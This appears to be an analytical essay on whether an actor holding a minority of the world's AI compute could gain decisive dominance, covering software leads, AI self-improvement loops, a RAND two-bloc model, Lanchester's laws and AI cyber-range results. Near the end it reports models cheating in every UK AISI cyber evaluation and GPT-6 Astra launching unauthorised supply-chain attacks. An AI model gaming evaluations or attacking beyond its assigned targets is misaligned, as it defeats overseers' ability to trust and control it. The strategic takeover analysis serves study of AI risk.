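Epoch got the four-month figure by taking the best open model available on each day and finding the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and repeated the comparison on resampled data. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient, and the lag is six months if the open model must actually have the higher score.

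The gap in index points suggests an even longer lag. It averaged eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If efficiency triples each year and the whole lag is due to software, the share needed is 41% with a four-month lead, 37% with six months and 31% with eight and a half.

Epoch AI warns that its method may understate how far open models lag, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves and open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't practise on. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags of six to seven months on cyber tasks and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

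These figures measure how capable the models are, which depends on how many chips a developer used as well as how good its software was. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, two points below GPT-5, which had come out nearly six months earlier. But Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much training compute, so the lag doesn't show that OpenAI had better software.

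This example shows that a follower can lag in capability even if the leader gets no more out of each chip. In that case e is at most 1, and the share needed stays at one half. The example doesn't prove that Moonshot had better software than OpenAI, because Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5's compute as speculative, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

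A leading American laboratory's closest competitors are other American laboratories with closed models, so a lead over open models is not a lead over every rival. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, a gap of about two months at the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Even if that gap were entirely due to software, it would lower the share OpenAI needed only to about 45% if efficiency tripled each year, or about 41% if it grew tenfold each year. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering. Companies may have better models that they haven't released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

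### More copies or a better model

The effective-share formula treats a threefold software lead as equivalent to three times as many chips. That is true if better software simply lets an actor run three copies of a model on the number of chips its rivals need to run one. But a software lead often produces a better model, and many copies of a weaker model may not match it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that language models sometimes gain an ability quite suddenly as training compute or efficiency increases. The first developer to reach that threshold may have a monopoly on the ability until rivals reach it too. If a minority holder of compute reached it first through better software, its effective share of the work that requires the ability would be 100%, whatever the formula gave. But Pilz and colleagues expect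 the largest spenders on compute to reach such thresholds first, and they note that an efficiency gain that everyone adopts leaves those spenders in the lead.

For other tasks, improving the model eventually stops helping much. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better model can add little. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once both sides have reached it, the side that can run more copies gets more done, so a minority holder with a much better model would again need half of the compute.

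Research falls somewhere in between. Models of self-improving AI usually assume that doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by a fixed proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. Teams can duplicate each other's work. Many experiments have steps that must be done in order, and extra chips can't shorten the sequence. Large groups must also divide up the work and combine the results, and copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

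If research speed rises only with the square root of compute, as Kokotajlo's guess implies, rivals with three times as many AI researchers are about 1.7 times as fast. An actor with a quarter of the world's compute could match them if each of its AI researchers got 1.7 times as much done, rather than the three times given by the formula. With a tenth of the compute, each would have to get three times as much done, rather than nine times.

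This helps only if the lead makes each copy better. If it instead lets the actor run more copies per chip, the extra copies face the same diminishing returns as the rivals' extra chips. The actor with a quarter of the compute then still needs three times as many copies per chip to match its rivals.

Trammell argues that at any moment there is a limit to how many researchers, human or artificial, can work on a problem productively. If both sides were past that limit, the rivals' extra chips would add nothing to their research, and a minority holder could keep pace without a software lead. But it couldn't pull ahead by running more copies. AI copies may be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their results, and better tools would raise the limit. He says researchers have barely studied how fast the limit can rise.

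An actor with a minority of compute is in a weaker position when the work consists of many separate jobs. Most of the rates of software progress above are for training, and a more efficient way to train a model doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it. An actor could have the best model and still run only a third as many copies as its rivals.

Ho's comparison of OpenAI's large and small models suggests that for many everyday jobs, the number of copies would matter more than how capable each copy is. He thinks the "mini" versions plausibly have several times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so the same chips could run several times as many copies. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models did considerably worse on some harder benchmarks and on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

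## Whether a software lead grows or fades

A four-month software lead is worth about 1.44 times as many chips if efficiency triples each year. If efficiency doubled every month, it would be worth 16 times as many, and an actor with 6% of the world's compute could match everyone else combined. If progress kept slowing, a four-month lead would be worth less each year. The lead would also shrink if rivals copied the leader's methods, for example from four months to two. Whether a small share of compute can be enough therefore depends on how fast software improves and how long a leader can keep its methods to itself.

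### When AI improves AI

Software progress could speed up through the software feedback loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Better software gets more work out of the same chips, so a laboratory can run more AI researchers, which improve the software further. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish this loop from two slower ones, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which robots build more chips. They expect the software loop to start first because it needs no new hardware.

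The loop does not guarantee acceleration, because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. The outcome depends on the return on research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. When AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the research input. If the return is above 1, the doubled input yields more than one further doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the return is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

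Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months when AI takes over the research, and twice as many researchers work twice as fast. With a return of 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and ten doublings take a little over three years instead of the five they would take at the initial pace. With a return of 3.6, ten doublings take about 15 months. With a return of 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before.

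Those three returns are the middle, top and bottom of an estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite. They put the chance that software alone can sustain acceleration at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but notes that they rest on limited data and simplified models. Training a new model takes about three months, which slows each turn of the loop, but developers can improve a finished model faster.

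Davidson and colleagues think the loop would favour whoever has the most chips and starts with the best algorithms. They don't say who would win if one actor had the chips and another the algorithms. If research speed depended only on the number of AI researchers, a software lead could make up for fewer chips. But a laboratory also needs chips to test its researchers' ideas.

### Whether experiments need more chips

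Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a laboratory with plenty of researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by choosing and designing its experiments better. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. A software feedback loop would then run short of experiments, unless improvements became easier to find as software got better, which they consider fairly implausible.

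Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the latest model became more expensive. When they counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

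The data can't show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first result is also fragile, because the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

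Later papers have not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and cites Josh You's estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. A constant error in the ratio of experiment compute to training compute would not distort Whitfill and Wu's results, but a ratio this uncertain may well have changed over ten years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments and models only the point at which AI can replace human researchers.

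Better software wouldn't remove a compute bottleneck on experiments. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also makes larger models worth training, so the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run stays the same. That number depends on the laboratory's research compute divided by the compute used to train its latest model. A laboratory with a quarter of the world's compute could run as many near-frontier experiments as rivals with three quarters if its latest model used a third as much compute as theirs. It might keep up in algorithms while falling behind in model size.

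### A model of two blocs

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models when a lead grows and when it fades. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes AI that can do any human job. It tracks the leader's advantage in technology (how capable its AI is), deployment (how widely its economy uses AI) and hardware (the chips, data centres and energy that run it). Each advantage is the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so zero means they are level.

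The leader starts with a temporary head start. Once that ends, and if neither bloc is short of hardware, two equations govern the technology gap x and the deployment gap z:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

The left-hand sides are the yearly changes in the gaps. λz is always negative, but λx can be negative or positive. When either is negative, its size measures how fast that gap closes by itself as the follower copies the leader. A λx of −0.14 halves the technology gap every five years. β measures how much wide use of AI improves the technology, for example by supplying data to learn from. ρ measures how much people's use of AI rises as the technology improves.

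If both λs are negative, the leader's advantage grows without limit when

βρ > λxλz

A technology gap held at a fixed size eventually supports a deployment gap ρ/|λz| times as large. That deployment gap would by itself support a technology gap β/|λx| times its own size, which is βρ/(λxλz) times the original technology gap. If this last ratio is above 1, the technology gap keeps growing, and if it is below 1, both gaps shrink to nothing.

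The feedback doesn't need to be strong for a lead to grow. If the technology gap halves every five years and the deployment gap every four, λxλz is about 0.024, and values of 0.16 for both β and ρ are enough. At those values, a 10% lead in deployment would add only about 1.6% a year to the lead in technology. Above the threshold, any lead grows, however small. The condition doesn't include any share of the world's compute, so a modest lead could become overwhelming without a majority.

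The model represents the software feedback loop as a positive λx. A technology lead then widens by itself, and the blocs diverge whatever the values of β and ρ.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy only as much AI as its hardware can run, but it can spend the extra income from its lead on more hardware. The condition for the blocs to diverge becomes βμ > λx(λh + μ), where μ is the rate at which extra income becomes extra hardware and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap closes. The follower is poorer, so it can't match the leader's investment. Sytsma calls this a moat because the shortage protects the leader, even though it seems to hold everyone back.

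In Sytsma's simulations, the leader always starts level with or ahead of its rival in hardware, but the equations can show how a leader with fewer chips would fare. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. With these values, a technology lead and a deployment deficit count equally if hardware is plentiful. A bloc with a third of its rival's deployment needs more than a threefold technology lead to pull ahead, which matches the effective-share formula for a holder of a quarter of the compute. If hardware is scarce, with the example's μ of 0.1 and λh of −0.2, a hardware deficit counts about three and a half times as much as a technology lead. A bloc with a third of its rival's hardware would need a nearly fiftyfold technology lead to pull ahead.

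### What the simulations assume

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew 4,000 combinations at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years with each. The runs differed in the length of the leader's head start and in how quickly investment responds to higher productivity. Sytsma counted in how many runs the gap was the kind that closes, and in how many the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

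| Head start | Investment responds | Gap closes | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | quickly | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slowly | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | quickly | 21.6% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the gap was of the kind that grows but had not reached a hundredfold. A longer head start barely changed how often the gap closed, but it made extreme gaps more common. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. The other 82 reached it without a positive λx, nearly all because of the leader's spending on hardware.

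These percentages reflect the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of the draws, and every such run diverges by construction. The gap closed in more than half of the remaining runs and reached a hundredfold in only about one in twenty. Someone who thinks self-reinforcing AI progress is unlikely should expect far fewer extreme outcomes than the table shows.

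The upper limit of 0.50 depends partly on a guess about copying. Sytsma started from estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times faster. Sytsma then assumed that half of that progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after the follower has copied what it can. No measurement supports the one-quarter figure. If the follower could copy almost all of the speed-up, the largest positive values of λx would drop out of the range.

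Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The more effective policy combined restrictions on the leader's access to chips with measures that slowed its research and its investment in hardware. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs that would otherwise have reached one when technology was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12% when it was. Acting early generally worked better than acting forcefully later.

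In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. Sytsma warns that the model covers income, not military or political power, and leaves out third parties and alliances. Because it has only two blocs, the model can't show whether a minority holder would do better against several rivals who refuse to share chips, or whether those rivals would unite once it pulled ahead.

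### How rivals catch up

Major technological leads have generally faded. Sytsma notes that Britain lost its lead in machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise.

AI can spread in more ways than a textile machine could. Announcing a result can help rivals. In the Forethought essay, Davidson gives the example of OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, which included a graph of how the model's performance improved as it used more compute to answer. He thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Selling access to a model lets rivals distil it. Spies can recruit employees, and hackers can steal the model itself. Rivals can also buy chips, phones or robots and take them apart.

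Commercial pressure makes this harder to prevent. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete fiercely to sell their services abroad, because AI will be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. An American AI might teach workers at a German factory to build better robots, which would leave both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them in Germany. A government could ban such sales, but the ban would make its own country poorer and might lose customers to Chinese companies. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized control of a country would be more willing than a democracy to accept those losses.

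The software feedback loop may even help followers. Suppose a leader uses its sixth model to build a seventh and the seventh to build an eighth, then sells access to the eighth. A fast follower can use the eighth to help build a ninth without having paid to develop any of the three. The better the leader's AI is at research, the more it helps rivals who can use it.

The leader can respond by using its best models only inside the company. It might sell a weaker model, a specialized one, or products its AI makes. It can also limit how much customers use, which matters if AI research takes a lot of computing. OpenAI, for example, already hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors cannot train on it, and it has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers.

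Keeping its best model secret is expensive for a company with few chips. A company with a tenth of the world's compute needs revenue to rent or buy more, and its best model is probably what customers would pay most for. Selling access lets rivals learn from the model, but the company may fall further behind in compute if it doesn't sell.

Theft would hurt an actor with a minority of the world's compute more than distillation would. A distilled model is usually a weaker copy, and a rival that rents access can run only as many copies as the leader allows. A rival that steals the model can run it on all of its own chips. The software lead would disappear, at least for that model, and whichever side had more chips could do more work with it. An actor with a quarter of the world's compute and a threefold software lead would see its effective share fall from 50% to 25% if everyone else obtained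 its software. A majority holder whose software leaked would still have a majority of the compute.

### Hoarding discoveries

A leader may not need to discover more than all its rivals combined. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project could pull ahead even if progress were gradual and spread across many projects. In his model, each project publishes some of its innovations and keeps others secret. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the most secret innovations is ahead.

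Suppose the leading project makes 12 innovations a month, four rivals make 10 each, and all of them publish half. Everyone gets the 26 published innovations. The leader also keeps 6 unpublished, while each rival keeps 5. The leader's advantage over any single rival grows by one innovation a month, even though it makes only 23% of the total. The gap would widen faster if having more innovations made a project more inventive, as the software feedback loop implies.

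The advantage disappears if the rivals cooperate. If the four shared their secrets, they would gain 20 private innovations a month against the leader's six. Kokotajlo thinks such sharing would be harder to organise than a trade bloc, because AI progress depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that if a coalition did succeed, it would be a single project with a decisive strategic advantage. That may be true, but the coalition would then have the advantage instead of the leader with a minority of the compute.

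Kokotajlo estimates the necessary lead from military history. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Germany's army of 1939, for example, would have overwhelmed the armies of 1910. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead would shrink to between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo thinks a project could keep a lead of that length, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still took four more years to build its own.

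In the essay's scenario, leaks, spying and sales shrink a leader's one-year lead to six months, which by then is worth 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace. But at 10 to 100 times the old speed, six months is worth only five to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for a six-month lead to match the 30 years needed according to Kokotajlo's history. At ten times the old speed, a project would need to keep a three-year lead, much longer than the lags between today's leading laboratories.

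Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more. He called the essay an argument by analogy and at best one argument among many. The essay assumed the AI researcher Paul Christiano's picture of gradual progress. After criticism, especially from Christiano, Kokotajlo added a note promising a significantly improved version.

### A story and some measurements

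Kokotajlo and four co-authors returned to these ideas in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario. An American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its research, keeps its best models inside the company and pulls ahead, even though Chinese spies steal one of its models. A real company in OpenBrain's position would need a large software lead to make up for its small share of the world's compute.

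OpenAI, for example, would need roughly an eightfold software lead, based on its compute use at the end of 2025. Suppose its rivals' software efficiency triples each year. If OpenAI made three years' worth of that progress each year, a 27-fold gain, its lead would grow ninefold annually and reach eightfold in about 11 months. If it made only two years' worth each year, reaching eightfold would take almost two years.

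OpenAI would also have to prevent theft for that whole time. If rivals stole its best model after six months, it would lose the threefold lead it had built and have to start again. The calculation also assumes that rivals don't speed up, although they would presumably be using AI in their own research. In both the story and the calculation, the minority holder wins only if its progress speeds up far more than anyone else's and stays secret for many months.

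The evidence so far suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity, compared with the four times needed.

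They describe this as a rough calculation from uncertain data. They also find that the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could cross the threshold soon. Below the threshold, AI can still make research faster for a while, but the acceleration fades unless researchers, chips or other inputs keep growing, so companies that can afford more chips have an advantage.

Revenue from better AI could pay for those chips. In the economic version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a company uses revenue from its AI to buy compute, which improves the AI. A company with a software lead could then gain a larger share of the world's compute before rivals caught up. This may already be happening, since Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, although a growing company can also buy chips with investors' money.

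Progress can be fast even if the self-improvement loop doesn't sustain itself. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but extra chips and staff can also produce a burst of progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1.

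Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to be better at some parts of research than others, which could produce spurts of progress that stop. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. If rivals gained nothing, a full doubling would be just enough for an actor with a third of the world's compute to match the rest combined.

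A self-sustaining loop might also improve only a narrow set of skills. AI might become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, because a computer can quickly check whether a change works, but improve little at tasks where success is slow or expensive to judge. The leader's software would then get far more out of each chip in AI research but not in running factories or planning a war.

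## When attack is easier than defence

An actor with a quarter of the world's compute could match its rivals' combined compute by disabling two thirds of their chips, without having to outproduce them. An actor with a third of the compute would have to disable half of its rivals' chips, and an actor with a tenth would have to disable 89%. A software lead reduces the share an actor has to disable. If software efficiency triples each year, a four-month lead reduces it from 67% to 52% for an actor with a quarter of the compute.

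*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought in which the first country to build superintelligence could neutralise its opponents' defences using few resources, then force every other AI programme to stop. The weapons it lists include cyberattacks that disable an opponent's ability to retaliate, and large, closely coordinated drone swarms. This school's view depends on a large lead in AI, but doesn't specify a share of compute.

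### How cheap an attack must be

An attacker has the advantage when attacking costs less than defending against the attack. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, measure the balance between attack and defence by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 and the defender has the advantage. If the ratio is below 1, the attacker has the advantage. The same ratio can describe other kinds of attack.

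Suppose that attack and defence both run on compute, and that an attacker needs c units of compute to overcome each unit used for defence. An actor with a share s of the world's compute can then overwhelm everyone else if s is at least c(1 − s). With a third of the world's compute, it can do this if attack takes no more than half as much compute as defence. The limit falls to a third for an actor with a quarter of the compute, and to a ninth for an actor with a tenth.

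This assumes that both sides put all their compute into the fight. If an actor had a quarter of the world's AI compute and its rivals had the rest but used only a tenth of it for defence, the actor could win even if attacking took 3.3 times as much compute as defending. Most AI chips now serve customers, so a surprise attack might succeed even if attack is no easier than defence.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, follow Glaser and Kaufmann in treating the benefit of moving first separately from the balance between attack and defence, though some writers count it as part of that balance. An actor with a minority of the compute would probably need both the benefit of moving first and easy attacks, meaning ones that take few resources, because easy attacks are little use to it if its rivals can recover and make easy attacks of their own.

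### Lanchester's laws

If both sides are ready and the fight becomes one of attrition, the smaller side needs better fighters. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better they must be. Suppose the smaller side has A units, which could be soldiers, drones or AI agents, and the larger side has B. Each of the smaller side's units is q times as effective as each of the larger side's.

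In hand-to-hand fighting, each soldier faces one opponent at a time, and the larger side's extra soldiers wait their turn. The smaller side knocks out q enemies for every unit it loses, or qA in total before it has nobody left. The sides are evenly matched when

qA = B

This is the linear law. Guns change the result, because everyone on the larger side can shoot at once. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

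dA/dt = −kB

dB/dt = −qkA

Here k is the rate at which one unit of the larger side knocks out enemies. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

qA dA = B dB

This means that qA² − B² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, the larger side runs out of units first, and if it is negative, the smaller side does. The sides are evenly matched when

qA² = B²

This is the square law. If each side's units are in proportion to its compute, an actor with a share s of compute needs a quality advantage of (1 − s)/s under the linear law, and the square of that under the square law. The last two columns of the table convert these advantages into months of software lead, assuming that efficiency triples each year and that all of the gain goes into better units.

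| Share of compute | Quality needed, linear law | Quality needed, square law | Lead, linear law | Lead, square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 2 times | 4 times | 7.6 months | 15 months |
| A quarter | 3 times | 9 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| A fifth | 4 times | 16 times | 15 months | 30 months |
| A tenth | 9 times | 81 times | 24 months | 48 months |

Lanchester gives the example of a machine gun that does the work of 16 rifles. It takes 250 machine-gunners to match 1,000 riflemen, not the 63 or so that dividing 1,000 by 16 would give. Each of the 250 attracts four times as much fire as a rifleman among the 1,000, so he lasts a quarter as long and does the work of only four riflemen before he is hit. If the riflemen can't aim at individuals and have to fire at a whole area, each gunner's value gets closer to that of 16 riflemen, as the linear law implies.

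The square law rewards numbers more than quality, so a threefold gain in numbers has the same effect as a ninefold gain in quality. If a software lead lets the holder of a quarter of the world's AI compute run three times as many agents on each chip as its rivals, it can match their combined numbers with agents no better than theirs. In research, where extra copies get in each other's way, quality could matter more than numbers.

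Lanchester's equations suit drones or armed robots shooting at one another better than cyberattacks, where the number of agents on each side is a poor guide to who would win. The equations assume that units disappear one by one and don't come back. But the owner of an AI agent can restart it after a defender shuts it down, so a side loses strength only when it loses chips or access to its targets. A single flaw in a widely used program might also let an attacker into thousands of machines, however many agents are defending them, and one repair can close it everywhere.

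Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the square law on data from several air campaigns and found that air combat, the kind of fighting Lanchester had in mind, did not follow it. Numbers also affected attackers and defenders differently, which a single quality figure can't capture. Some analysts use a power of 1.5 as a compromise between the linear and square laws, which would require the holder of a quarter of the compute to be about five times better. Lanchester acknowledged that his equations left out morale and leadership. His figures of three and nine are best taken as rough bounds for a war of attrition between machines.

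### When both sides spend more

The cost ratio may change as the two sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a country building a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker can go around it, but a wall twice as long leaves no gap. The French fortifications of the 1930s, the Maginot Line, didn't cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

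They apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. Suppose a defender's systems contain N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. On average, as long as neither side has found them all, that leaves

A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can use the nine that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker can use 25, and if each finds 90, it can use nine again. More effort on both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender.

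Garfinkel and Dafoe compare sides that invest equally, but the formula also works when they invest unequally. In the table below, a hypothetical actor with a quarter of the compute faces rivals who find three times as many flaws and share what they find. Each side runs software with the same 100 flaws and fixes those it discovers.

| Flaws found by the holder of a quarter | Flaws found by its rivals | Flaws it can use against them | Flaws they can use against it |
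|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 7 | 27 |
| 20 | 60 | 8 | 48 |
| 30 | 90 | 3 | 63 |
| 33 | 100 | 0 | 67 |

The smaller side always has fewer usable flaws than its rivals, and eventually it has none. Its best chance is early, when it still has seven or eight. If one flaw is enough to cripple an opponent, either side could do it then, and the larger side's extra flaws help it little if it is hit first.

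Other kinds of weapon may behave differently. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping a missile, and the defender fires three at every missile. If the attacker launches 10 missiles, an average of 1.25 get through. If it launches 100 and the defender fires 300 interceptors, an average of 12.5 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever put enough interceptors in the sky to reverse this pattern, because the interceptors would interfere with one another. Defensive drones might manage it, since they can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

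Better AI affects the search for software flaws much as more investment by both sides does, so in this model it should help attackers first and defenders later. But AI tools may tend to find the same flaws as one another, which would favour defenders from the start. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect ambiguous. They think defenders would clearly win in the long run if AI let them find most of the flaws in their software faster than programmers introduced new ones.

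### What AI can do to a network

The best public evidence on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model gets in taking them over by itself. One range imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

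In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, but failed on a second range built around industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten.

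With only ten attempts, these rates are very uncertain. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The trend is clearer. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer four months ahead has models that can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long.

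Compute matters in these tests as well. AISI let the models read and write up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and it expects a larger budget would have produced better results. An actor with more chips can run longer attempts and more of them, so a minority holder can't assume that easy attacks will favour it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, makes a similar point about research. When an answer is easy to check, AI can make a huge number of attempts and needs only one to work. The paper suggests that strategic advantage may come to depend less on scarce experts and more on compute and energy.

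None of the results shows that AI could take down a well-defended data centre. The test networks were small, and the models started with access to them. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the models weren't penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A model with a 30% success rate has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but a defender who is watching could discover a surprise attack after the first failure.

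AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active defenders, but by late October it had announced no results from them on its blog. In July, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

Models also attack targets their operators didn't ask them to. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An actor planning a secret strike would need its agents to attack only their assigned targets, because one unrequested attack could expose the plan or bring in a new enemy.

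### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can run the same models on their own systems and fix the flaws they find. AISI said in May that defenders were already reporting significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, and its own engineers later used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their research platform. AISI also recommends ordinary precautions such as installing security updates promptly and strictly controlling access to systems. A developer with an unusually capable model can help by giving defenders access before releasing it more widely.

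Rivals with three quarters of the compute can search for their own flaws three times as hard as an attacker with a quarter. That advantage disappears for flaws that only the attacker's model is good enough to find. If the rivals' models can't find 10 of the 100 flaws in the earlier example, those 10 stay open no matter how many copies the rivals run. A minority holder's best chance is therefore to get a better model and use it before its rivals have one as good.

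An attacker with a lead in AI might not have long to use it. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gaps between leading American laboratories are smaller still. The attacker would have to find flaws and prepare its attack within those few months. Defenders are short of time too, because a fix protects a machine only once its owner has installed it.

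### From a successful attack to dominance

Chips disabled by a successful cyberattack are usually still intact, and their owners can use them again once they have cleaned or replaced the software. Physical destruction would have a longer effect, but factories would keep making chips. Suppose an actor with 25 of the world's 100 chips destroys all 75 of its rivals' chips. If factories make another 100 chips over the next year and sell them in the old proportions, the actor ends the year with 50 chips and its rivals with 75, which gives it 40% of the total. If it had destroyed only two thirds of its rivals' chips, it would end the year with a third of the total. Suppliers might well refuse to sell to the attacker at all.

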